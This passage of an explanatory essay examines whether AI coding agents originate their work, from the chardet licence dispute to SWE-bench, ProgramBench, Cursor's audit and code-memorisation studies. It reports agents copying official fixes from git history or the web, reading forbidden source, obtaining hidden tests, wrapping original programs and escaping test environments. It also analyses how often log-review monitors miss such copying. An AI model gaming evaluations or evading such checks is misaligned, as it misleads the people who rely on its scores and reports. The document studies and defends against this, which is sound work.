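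He adds that encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox use similar methods, so these are simply good ways to solve the problem. That helps him against Pilgrim, but it weakens any claim that Claude originated the new design. Those detectors are also public, and Claude has probably trained on them, so the design could be new to chardet and still come from somewhere else.

### The argument between Pilgrim and Blanchard

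Blanchard admits that Pilgrim is right about the procedure. But Pilgrim believes that exposure to the old code is decisive, whereas Blanchard regards a clean room as a means to an end and thinks that measuring the finished code can serve the same end. American law is closer to Blanchard's view, since NEC and Connectix both won although their engineers had studied the original code.

Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, also sees no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says that as far as he knows, nobody, including Pilgrim, has identified protected material that survives in the new version. He adds that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright and calls the rewrite one of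 the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen.

In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) says that if you throw away all the code and start again, you have a new ship that only carries the old name. He admits to bias, having wanted chardet under a different licence for years. He wrote that Blanchard had pointed Claude only at the public interface and the tests, but the log later showed that Claude had also read several source files. His conclusion may still hold, but he would need to argue that those files made no important difference.

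Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, reached a similar practical conclusion. Blanchard quotes him as seeing no reason, for now, to reject AI-written programs over legal risk if someone has verified that they have little in common with other works. Perens compares AI to a blender whose output nobody can trace to a single source. That comparison does not quite fit the recall check, in which Claude gave Blanchard a recognisable description of chardet, with some errors. It may suit much AI-written code, but someone has to check each case, which is presumably why Perens asks for verification.

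Several people thought Blanchard caused much of the trouble by keeping the name chardet. Corbet said a new library called "detectchar" would have drawn far fewer objections. Blanchard kept the old name so that millions of users would get the faster version automatically. The name affects whether users feel misled about the licence, but it has no bearing on where the code came from.

### Whether training counts as access

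American courts infer copying from access and similarity. Whether Claude's training counts as access hardly matters for chardet, because Blanchard knew the old code and some of it was in Claude's context. The question would be decisive for a project in which nobody involved had read the original and the transcripts showed no contact with it, because the model's training would then be the only possible source of copying.

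Meeker suggests that AI can act as a "neutral actor" between the person who knows the old code and the new implementation. This works if the old code wasn't in the model's training data, but a popular open-source library probably was. The situation then resembles that of George Harrison, who was held liable for copying a song he did not realise he was remembering. The law firm Reed Smith leaves open whether an agent can be the clean team for public code that may have been in its training data, and whether the result would be independent creation or a derivative work.

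Blanchard accepts that his case differs from older clean rooms in this respect. He replies that only the output matters legally, so the question is whether the training led to a derivative work, and his similarity tests suggest that it didn't. If courts instead counted all training as access, hardly any current model could serve as the clean team for well-known open-source software. Developers could still win such cases, but only by showing that the programs are different.

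Computer scientists have tried to replace the yes-or-no question about access with a measurement. One proposal, near access-freeness, compares a model with a hypothetical "safe" model that never trained on the work in question. In its strictest form, it requires that for every prompt $x$ and every possible output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\, p_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x),$$

where $k$ is a small number. If the safe model would almost never write a particular passage, the real model must almost never write it either. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that this is not enough, because a model that meets the condition can still enable word-for-word copying. It is easy to see one reason to worry. The condition limits how much each answer can reveal, but a coding agent generates a great many answers, and small amounts add up. Nobody could have applied the test to chardet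 anyway without a version of Claude that had never seen it.

No court has ruled on a rewrite like Blanchard's. The closest decision came on 16 September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, explains that the case concerned Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers the removal of copyright notices and similar information. According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court held that Copilot, the coding assistant at issue, creates new code and doesn't strip notices from copies. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court found the programmers had not properly raised their argument about the code that went into the AI. The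 ruling therefore does not decide whether training is access.

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who posts as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis of the chardet case and it would take a long time. Meanwhile, he advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

### Clean rooms for sale

Blanchard's critics feared that anyone could now remove an unwanted licence by having an AI rewrite the code. Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan turned the idea into a service called Malus, which offers to recreate open-source packages without their licence obligations. Customers upload a list of the packages they want replaced. Accounts differ on how serious it is. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* describes a mock website for a fake service, and Willison also took it for a joke. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating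 Copyright* reports that Malus is satire but does work, and that a registered company runs it and takes payment. Both accounts could be accurate if the website changed between them.

Hexaware's *AI Clean Room Engineering* says that one set of Malus's agents looks only at public material about a package. Malus's process would then resemble Compaq's more closely than Blanchard's did. But if the agents that write the code use an ordinary commercial model, that model was probably trained on the packages they are replacing, and separating the agents does not change that.

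The training problem is smaller when the original source code was never public. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of programs that imitate seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. He reportedly built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and describes them as clean-room reimplementations. Claude presumably never had access to Photoshop's current source code, though its training data certainly included a great deal about Photoshop. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) points out that nobody yet knows how much Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would withstand scrutiny. When Guadamuz asked Claude about its abilities, it replied that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

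### Instructions are not isolation

Before Blanchard published the log, his critics had only a general suspicion that Claude had seen the old code. Now they can argue about particular files and dates, such as whether the table of renamed encodings matters or whether anything in the detection engine changed after 27 February. The log also showed that Blanchard was wrong when he announced, before going through the transcripts closely, that there was no access to the old source.

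The transcripts are still Blanchard's own record. He says that he removed nothing, and the many awkward details in them make this easier to believe, but no outsider watched the sessions or confirmed that the set is complete. Project records are also easy to revise. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) originally described version 7.0.0, released on 2 March, as MIT-licensed. Blanchard switched to 0BSD, an even more permissive licence, on 24 March, and the changelog now lists 0BSD as the licence for that version. He announced the change and it does no harm here, but someone who read only the current entry would not know that the version was first released under the MIT licence.

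The clearest lesson from the log is that an instruction alone did not keep Claude's subagents away from the old code. Blanchard told Claude not to look at it, but a subagent tried to list it on the first day. A refused permission stopped that subagent, and afterwards it no longer came across the folder. Two days later, nothing prevented other subagents from reading an old source file to find out how a setting worked. They seem to have been trying to do the job well, since reading the old source is a sensible way to make new software compatible with it. An instruction works only if every subagent receives it, remembers it and applies it to the task at hand.

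Blanchard says he should have set stricter limits. He could have kept the old code off the computer, blocked the agents' access to the internet, and supplied the documentation himself. These limits would have prevented the unplanned reading on 27 February, but Claude would still have remembered how chardet worked.

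## Coding benchmarks that block outside sources or search the log for them

Organisations that test coding agents have thousands of runs to check, whereas Blanchard had one project and knew what he was looking for. They can block the agent's access to the answer, or allow access and search its log afterwards for signs of copying. Because they give the same tasks to many models, they can also count how often each approach fails.

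Coding benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A score shows what a model can do only if the model worked out the answers itself, so benchmark developers need much the same evidence as anyone who wants to certify that an AI originated its work.

### The repairs left inside SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test in which agents looked up later versions of the code, appeared in 2023. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the benchmark's developers built each task from a resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that fixed the bug. The agent gets the report and the project as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used to grade its work. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and everything that worked before still works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that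 people checked by hand.

To recreate a project as it stood before a repair, developers usually copy the whole repository and move it back to an earlier commit, which is a saved snapshot of the project. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that moving back changes the files in the folder but leaves the later commits in git's storage. They can remain there for some time even after someone deletes every label that points to them. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but the code missed some of it.

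An agent could therefore search the project's later commits for the one that matched the bug report and read the fix. Jacob Kahn reported in 2025, on SWE-bench's GitHub page, that agents were doing this. The evidence came from run logs, which contained the commands and their output. In one log, an agent working on the testing tool pytest noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

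The maintainers had read many such logs before then without noticing. They said only recent models had started to do it, and only in a small fraction of runs. That was a guess at first, because they had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check old runs.

Later evidence supports them. The maintainers removed the later history from the test environments in October 2025, and *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the solutions in the 20 most recent submissions had used it. The leak probably changed few published scores. But the repair needed more work in early 2026, and it did not reach copies people had already downloaded. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, was still using old copies when it ran the tests that its researcher Naman Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

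### With one route closed, agents used another

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because test material had contaminated models' training data, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that agents also found fixes in SWE-bench Pro's stored history, and that another benchmark in the SWE-bench family has the same weakness.

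A model without internet access can still find the answer if the test environment contains it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes tests with no internet access in which the public SWE-bench Pro environments could still contain later commits. The researchers compared the environments as released, the same environments with added instructions about git, and a cleaned version with the later history removed. The paper reports that all four Qwen models in the comparison scored higher when they received the git instructions.

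Cursor had an AI auditor read the logs of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The auditor concluded that Claude had found the official fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor then repeated the benchmark with only a single snapshot of each project and no network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

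The fall in the score greatly understates how much Claude copied. Only 37% of its successes were its own work, so if it had needed every repair it looked up, its sealed score would have been about 32%. It scored 73%, so it could probably have fixed the bug unaided in roughly three quarters of the cases where it copied a repair and passed. Readers can use the sealed score to judge how capable Claude is, but to judge where a particular repair came from they need the share of successes that were copied, 63%, because an agent that copies a repair has not originated it, even if it could have.

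Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the 63% is uncertain. The drop in scores does not depend on the auditor. Cursor also had little reason to exaggerate the drop, because the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point, so an environment that worked well enough for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

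Cursor's sealed environment still had possible gaps. An agent might get a newer release of the program from a package site, as agents in NIST's tests did, and the environment can contain hints as well as answers. In one task, based on a 2019 bug report, the test machine had a newer copy of jq, the program the agent had to fix. When the agent ran that copy, the bug did not appear, so the agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

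### Answers that search agents found online

The same problem affects ordinary question-and-answer tests when the model can search the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on questions from three public benchmarks. They recorded every web page the agents retrieved, then searched the addresses for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Some of these copies included the answers. The effects were largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts.

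The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA, and 2–4% in GPQA. In some logs, an agent works out its own answer, finds a different one in the dataset, and submits the dataset's answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was more than 20 percentage points more accurate on these questions than on the rest. These questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were involved, the effect on the whole exam's score is at most about half a point, but that can change the order of the leading models.

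Blocking one site left the others open. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages had therefore helped, perhaps because some discussed the questions. The date filter was also imperfect, because it relied on the dates Perplexity recorded for each page.

Searching the log also misses any address that nobody thought to list. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, instead had an AI model read the retrieved text and decide whether it contained the answer. They tested medical benchmarks, whose questions often appear on exam-preparation sites. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, an agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

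They also compared their detector with human readers. On one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms, but it had reported only about ten leaks there, so the rate could easily be several points higher or lower. On another benchmark, people checked only the cases the detector had flagged and agreed with about 95% of them, so this check doesn't measure how many leaks it missed.

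### How ProgramBench keeps the source code away

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, comes much closer to an IBM-style clean room. An agent receives a working program and its user documentation, and must write new source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median original program has about 8,600 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

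All the original programs are open source, so anyone can download the code. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program's project from its help text and downloaded the source from GitHub. Occasionally an agent submitted the original program inside a thin wrapper. The benchmark's designers added four main barriers.

The agent works without an internet connection in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Programs inside the container can still connect to each other over a local network, which matters because 18 of the tasks involve tools such as web clients.

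The designers also build each program from source in one container and copy only the finished file into another, where the tested agent works. At first they used a single container and had an AI-written script delete the source after the build. The scripts usually found the source but missed caches, hidden files and partly built pieces, which agents later discovered. The designers add documentation to the second container after another agent has removed any description of the program's inner workings. They also add sample files, such as images, that the tested agent could not easily make, and replace the project's history with a single anonymous commit because branch names and old messages could identify the project.

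The third barrier is execute-only permission. A user who can run a file can normally also read it, and an agent that can read a compiled program can reverse-engineer it, as Accolade did with Sega's games. ProgramBench removes read permission to prevent this. This barrier holds only if the agent's account cannot override file permissions. At scoring time, ProgramBench also deletes any copy of the original program, so a submission that wraps it fails.

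Finally, the agent being evaluated never sees the tests. The benchmark has nearly 250,000 tests, with a median of 770 per task. Another AI agent wrote most of them and took the rest from the projects' own tests. That agent could see the source code, but the tests check only what a user could observe, such as the text a program prints or the files it creates. If the agent being evaluated could read the tests, or submit repeatedly and see the results, it could write code to satisfy each one. Cursor's auditor found a run in which an agent had obtained hidden tests and copied an expected error message into its code.

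The agent may still run the original program as often as it likes, because that is how it learns what to build. For four representative models, such experiments made up between 23% and 34% of all actions. The arrangement resembles Compaq's, except that the agent, in the second programmer's role, can run the original as well as read a written specification. A finished solution is therefore evidence that the agent rebuilt the program without its source code, though the behaviour still came from the original.

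ProgramBench is hard under these conditions. In May, none of nine models passed every test on any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. By 30 September, GPT-5.5 had passed an average of 71.5% of tests per task in a system that plans and assigns the agent's work step by step, and 58.0% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 67.2% in the same planning system and 65.5% in Claude Code. These averages, from *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), are not comparable with the 3%, because a program can pass most of its tests and still lack something important.

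### What happened when the internet was on

At first, Yang and colleagues left the internet on, told the agents not to look for source code, and had AI judges search the logs for violations. Four models attempted the tasks this way in the experiment they report.

Nine AI judges, three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently read the full command history of each run. The designers used three model families to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Each judge looked for two violations: obtaining the source code and wrapping the original program. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

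In ProgramBench, the judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Among the first three models, 79–95% of the flagged runs involved looking up source code, which all four had been instructed not to do. The chardet log contained a few cases of subagents accessing old code despite an instruction not to. ProgramBench measures how often such failures occur, though only for these models and this prompt.

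The nine judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models, but their majority verdicts may still be reliable, since a single dissenter counts as disagreement. If each judge independently erred on 5% of tasks, all nine would agree on only $0.95^9$, or 63%, of tasks, yet a majority vote would almost always be right.

Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, takes this into account. If $A$ is the average share of pairs of judges who agree on a task, and $E$ is the share that would agree by chance, then

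$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The pooled value over 786 tasks was 0.57, which people usually call moderate. For GPT 5 mini it was only 0.16, partly because there was so little cheating to find. If judges vote "cheating" just 2% of the time, they agree on about 96% of pairs by chance, so a few stray votes are enough to bring kappa close to zero.

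Many of the disagreements arose because the rule itself was unclear, which is a more serious problem than random error. While rebuilding a tool called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other people's libraries stored on the machine. Five judges counted this as looking up source code, and four said it was legitimate because the files were not part of handlr. On another task, the same model read public web documentation about the target project's code. Only four of the nine judges counted that as looking up source code, so the run passed. Adding more judges would not settle cases like these, because somebody has to decide which inputs count as the target work.

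Writing better rules was also hard. When the designers banned particular methods, more capable models used others, such as getting the source code through a package manager instead of GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hesitated over whether it was allowed to download a library FFmpeg needed, because the library was in the same repository as FFmpeg's source code.

Yang and colleagues blocked the network because cheating was common and detection was unreliable. They kept the written rules, mainly so that agents would not waste time on attempts that could not succeed. This was reasonable for a benchmark whose tasks need no outside information, but they had to leave out programs that do need it, such as a chess client that connects to an online server and a Wikipedia reader.

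### How reliably AI judges read logs

Yang and colleagues compared their judges with one another, which measures consistency. Measuring accuracy requires a trusted answer to compare with, which two other projects got from human readers.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to judge whether agents had taken them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 cases, most of them chosen because they were difficult. In the 23 usable cases where the judges agreed, their shared verdict matched the human label 18 times (78%). The sample was small, and accuracy on ordinary runs was probably higher because they would be easier to judge. Still, the result shows that two models can agree and both be wrong, which is a reason for caution about majority votes.

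An AI judge's reliability also depends on what it has to look for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read certain files, but less well when they had to follow every action through a long log and decide whether the whole run had obeyed its instructions.

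An ordinary text search of the log can catch a command that downloads the target project from GitHub, because the command is a single line. Copying is harder to find if an agent reads a hint early on and uses it hundreds of steps later. ProgramBench's logs are long enough for this to matter, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868 commands per task in the main experiment.

Teams of agents produce even longer logs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran ProgramBench with a lead agent and several helpers. Teams averaged 44 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with about 20 for a single agent using the same model. All the agents shared one sandbox, so a single network block covered the whole team, but a reviewer would have had to read every agent's log.

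### The doubt that remains after a log review

How far a passing review can be trusted depends on how much copying the reviewer catches. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs copy the target work, and that the reviewer never accuses an honest run. A reviewer who catches 95% of the copying finds 19 of the 20, so 81 runs pass and one of them (1.2%) copied. A reviewer who catches 60% finds 12, so 88 runs pass and eight of them (9.1%) copied.

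In general, if a share $c$ of runs copy and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those, the chance that a run copied although it passed is

$$P(\text{copied} \mid \text{passed review}) = \frac{c(1-d)}{1-cd}.$$

If 20% of the work is again copied and the detector catches 83.3% of the copies, the rate Wang and colleagues measured, then 4.0% of the work that passes is copied. Their detector's task was fairly easy, since it only had to recognise an answer in a retrieved page.

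The true rate of copying is also hard to know. ProgramBench's judges flagged 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, but that counts only the copying they found. If they caught 60% of the runs that involved copying and had no false positives, then a third of all runs involved copying, including about 17% of the runs they didn't flag.

The figures get worse when people certify only successful runs, as they usually want to, because an agent that copies the answer nearly always succeeds, while an honest agent often fails at a hard task. Suppose copying always works and honest attempts succeed one time in ten.

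| Share of copying that the reviewer catches | Copied, among all runs that pass review | Copied, among successful runs that pass review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 83.3% | 4.0% | 29% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 50% |

So the same review gives much weaker assurance on hard problems than on easy ones, and people are most likely to ask where a solution came from when the problem is hard.

False accusations matter less for this purpose because they make a certifier throw away honest work but hardly change the share of copies among the remaining runs.

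Isolation makes copying rare. If gaps in a sandbox let one run in 1,000 copy, and a reviewer catches only 60% of those, the chance that a run that passes review was copied is about 0.04%. That is about 30 times lower than when a reviewer catches 95% of copying but the network is open. Log review is still useful because it can reveal a gap that the designers missed, as it did for SWE-bench.

### Agents that search a sealed environment

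A network block can fail, so somebody has to check that it worked. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped their test environments, and Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 runs.

In November 2026, Gui published a test of what agents do when the official fix is unavailable. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks drawn from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui had removed the projects' later history, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

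The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, for which Gui found only one possible attempt and judged it to be ordinary work on the problem. In Cursor's study, the same model looked up the answer in more than half of its runs. Among other differences between the set-ups, Cursor's agents could use the internet and edit files, while Gui's could only read the code and propose a repair. Jain also found more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A model's good behaviour in one environment is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour in another.

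Failed searches slightly support the claim that the answer never reached the agent, because each one tests the barrier and the log records that nothing came back. If the network were on, a reviewer would have to establish what every search returned and whether the agent used it.

Gui counts an agent as honest if it writes a repair from memory, because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. That standard makes sense for a study of cheating, but it would not support a claim that the agent originated the repair. In one of Gui's runs, a model working on an FFmpeg video decoder recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the change. The block stopped the download but could not prevent the model from using what it remembered.

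ProgramBench has the same gap. Its instructions tell the agent to work from observed behaviour even if it recognises the program, but nothing enforces this. An experiment that tried to make recall harder by requiring a different programming language gave mixed results. All 200 original programs are public, so recall is a realistic danger. Samway and colleagues report that models already score close to the maximum on part of Commit0, another benchmark in which agents rebuild public software libraries, and suspect that this is because the models trained on those libraries.

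## A C compiler written offline, and how much code models recall from training

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini announced in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 Claude agents had written a compiler for the programming language C. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the use of Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code in another language, Rust, and can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three processor families.

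Carlini called the C compiler "a clean-room implementation" because Claude never had internet access. Blanchard later wished he had blocked internet access for chardet. But the older sense of "clean room" requires that the builder has never seen the original, and Claude had almost certainly trained on public C compilers.

### What the agents could reach

Each agent worked in its own container and exchanged code with the others through a shared repository. Carlini wrote the instructions and built the tests but let the agents choose their own tasks. The agents had no internet access, so they could not download the source code of GCC or Clang, the two best-known open-source C compilers.

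The agents could run GCC, though. When they started on the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten tests. Different agents could now work on different bugs.

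This feedback locates Claude's mistakes and reveals little about how GCC works. But anyone who can run GCC can also have it print the processor instructions it produces for a given C program, which is effectively a worked answer. Carlini doesn't say whether the agents did this. Doing so would have shown them GCC's output but not its source code, much as ProgramBench allows.

The files in the containers raise a more serious question. Carlini had the agents compile real projects such as SQLite, Redis and Lua, so the agents had the source code for those projects. Programmers who examined the published repository said the test projects also included several small C compilers. If that is right, an agent could have read a target work without network access. The same programmers reported that Claude's compiler behaves like one of these, chibicc, in about 30 unusual cases. An agent could have got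 that behaviour from the files or from training, and only a record of what the agents read could show which.

Carlini's script saved the output of every session to a log file, but his post offers only the source code for download. The repository's public history records what the agents wrote but gives little evidence of what they read.

### What compiler experts thought

Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project and Clang, studied the repository and recognised a good deal of LLVM in it, including the GetElementPtr instruction and the Mem2Reg step (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he saw nothing novel in the result. He also mentions observers who found standard header files and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions.

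The names are good evidence of influence. GetElementPtr calculates where in memory one item of a larger structure sits. Every C compiler has to do that, but it doesn't have to use that name. Claude could have learned the name from LLVM's documentation, where it appears throughout, rather than from LLVM's source code. The overall design is weaker evidence, because Carlini had asked for part of it. His instructions specified SSA, a form of program used by both LLVM and GCC in which each variable is assigned a value only once. "Large swaths" is Lattner's impression as an expert, and he gives no measurement to support it.

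Lattner calls it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for drawing on earlier work, and says he learned from GCC when he built Clang.

John Regehr's research group writes programs that test compilers. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr (2026) started from a report that Claude's compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by one of the group's tools and 5 of 101 from another. He had OpenAI's Codex repair 11 bugs, after which about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no more. One of the bugs affected the negation of unsigned numbers. In C, negating an unsigned 8 normally gives 4,294,967,288, because unsigned numbers wrap round at zero, but Claude's compiler could treat the answer as −8.

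Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug this basic in GCC. Shared errors pointed to copying in the *Uniden* case, so errors that GCC lacks suggest that at least the passages containing them weren't copied from it. They are stronger evidence against accurate recall than against recall in general, since someone translating from memory also makes mistakes. Regehr notes that the training data of such models contains many C compilers, and that current models seem very good at carrying ideas from one programming language to another.

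The programmer who created Redis, and who writes as antirez, approved of keeping the internet and other compilers' source code away from the agents. He thought Carlini should have given them processor manuals and research papers as well, since a clean room allows both. He then tried his own version with an emulator, a program that imitates a particular machine, for the Z80 processor of the 1970s:

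1. He wrote a specification of what he wanted.
2. One Claude session collected documentation from the web and extracted the facts into files. He then deleted that session, in case it had come across source code.
3. A new session wrote the emulator from the files. He told it not to use the internet or search the disk for similar code, and watched to make sure.
4. Fresh sessions of Claude and Codex, which he told that the code was probably stolen, compared it with the major Z80 emulators and found no evidence of theft.

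The work took 20 to 30 minutes and produced 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding sets of tests. This is closer to Compaq's division of labour than Carlini's project was, and since antirez published the fact files, anyone can check them for copied code. But both sessions ran on the same weights, so deleting the first removed only what was in its context.

He also argues that how the agents worked is evidence against recall. Claude built the emulator one group of instructions at a time, making mistakes and debugging them, rather than writing out a finished program. He adds that Carlini's agents did badly at the assembler, the part that turns symbolic instructions into numbers. Writing an assembler is a mechanical job with many public examples, so a model that had stored its whole training set should have done it well.

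This refutes the idea that a model stores a copy of everything, but a model could still have stored a great deal. The assembler is also a weak example. Carlini wrote that the agents had only just started on it, and *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison from 8 February, already lists an assembler and a linker among the compiler's parts. A better test, which antirez suggests but had no time to run, would be to repeat the Z80 project without documentation and compare the results.

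His main claim is that models can recite some well-known code if asked, but don't "spontaneously emit copies" during ordinary work. Researchers at Meta have since published directly relevant figures.

### Counting matching sequences in 186 projects

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a complete working project from each of 186 specifications. Each specification describes the behaviour of a real open-source project, typically with about 7,400 lines of code. The agent starts with an empty folder and no network, and passes only if its project passes every hidden test. Unlike ProgramBench, E2E-SWE doesn't let the agent run the original program, so the agent works from the specification, some preinstalled libraries and whatever the model recalls from training.

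To estimate how much the models remembered, Ding and colleagues cut each code file into tokens, the small units of a program such as names, numbers and brackets. They then took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the new code and checked whether it also occurred in the original. If $G_{12}$ is the collection of such runs in the generated code and $R_{12}$ the collection in the original, then

$$\text{12-gram containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

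Suppose a model writes 112 tokens that exactly match a stretch of the original. A run of 12 can begin at any of the first 101 tokens, so all 101 runs match. Changing one token in the middle breaks the 12 runs that include it, which leaves 89 matches, or 88%. If every tenth token changes, no run matches, because each one includes at least one changed token. A disguised copy could therefore score zero, and renaming one frequently used variable might be enough.

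The score also depends on where the changes fall. If 10% of the tokens in a long file change at random, about $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of the 12-token runs still match. A score of 50% could mean that a model copied half the file exactly and wrote the rest afresh, or that it reproduced the whole file with about one token in 18 changed at random.

The measure divides by the length of the new code, so 98% means that nearly all of the new code appears in the original. The model may still have left out much of the original, and models usually wrote shorter projects than the people did.

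| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| The other eight models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Some overlap is inevitable, since programmers open files and loop over lists in similar ways, and the specification dictates some of the names. The eight models in the last row give a rough idea of how much, as none exceeded 33.3% on any task. Common habits and shared names can therefore hardly explain 98%. In those projects, Claude reproduced the original from memory. Fable 5 exceeded 50% on about one task in six.

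The agents had ordinary instructions to build a project, with no request for the original code, and antirez expected no copying in that situation. His claim holds up better for Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the C compiler, whose highest score was 33.3%. That is only mildly reassuring about the compiler, because GCC and LLVM are far more famous than most of these projects, and their code and discussions of it probably appear many more times in a model's training data. Also, a C++ routine that Claude translated into Rust would score close to zero.

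### Why similar success rates do not make recall harmless

Ding and colleagues also asked whether recall helped. For the three Claude models at the top of the table, they compared success rates on tasks above 50% containment with those on all other tasks. Fable 5 did 0.6 percentage points worse on the high-overlap tasks, Opus 5 did 9.6 points better and Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better. They conclude that overlap with the original is far from guaranteeing success.

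That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that recall made no difference. Each model had only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks, so chance could shift these figures by about 20 points either way. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Suppose Claude solved 65% of the tasks in each group, but would have solved only 40% of the high-overlap tasks without any memory of the originals. The success rates would match even though recall had added 25 points to one of them. The comparison group isn't free of recall either, because it includes projects with 45% overlap and any that Claude paraphrased.

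Success rates are irrelevant to provenance, as they were when Claude looked up repairs in Cursor's study. A near-copy with one error is still a near-copy, even though it fails a strict test.

### Recall without matching text

A model can also remember what a piece of code does and write it differently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing a model before and after it trained on a certain set of functions. Each version received the opening of a function, without its explanatory comment, and wrote the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the two completions on about ten inputs.

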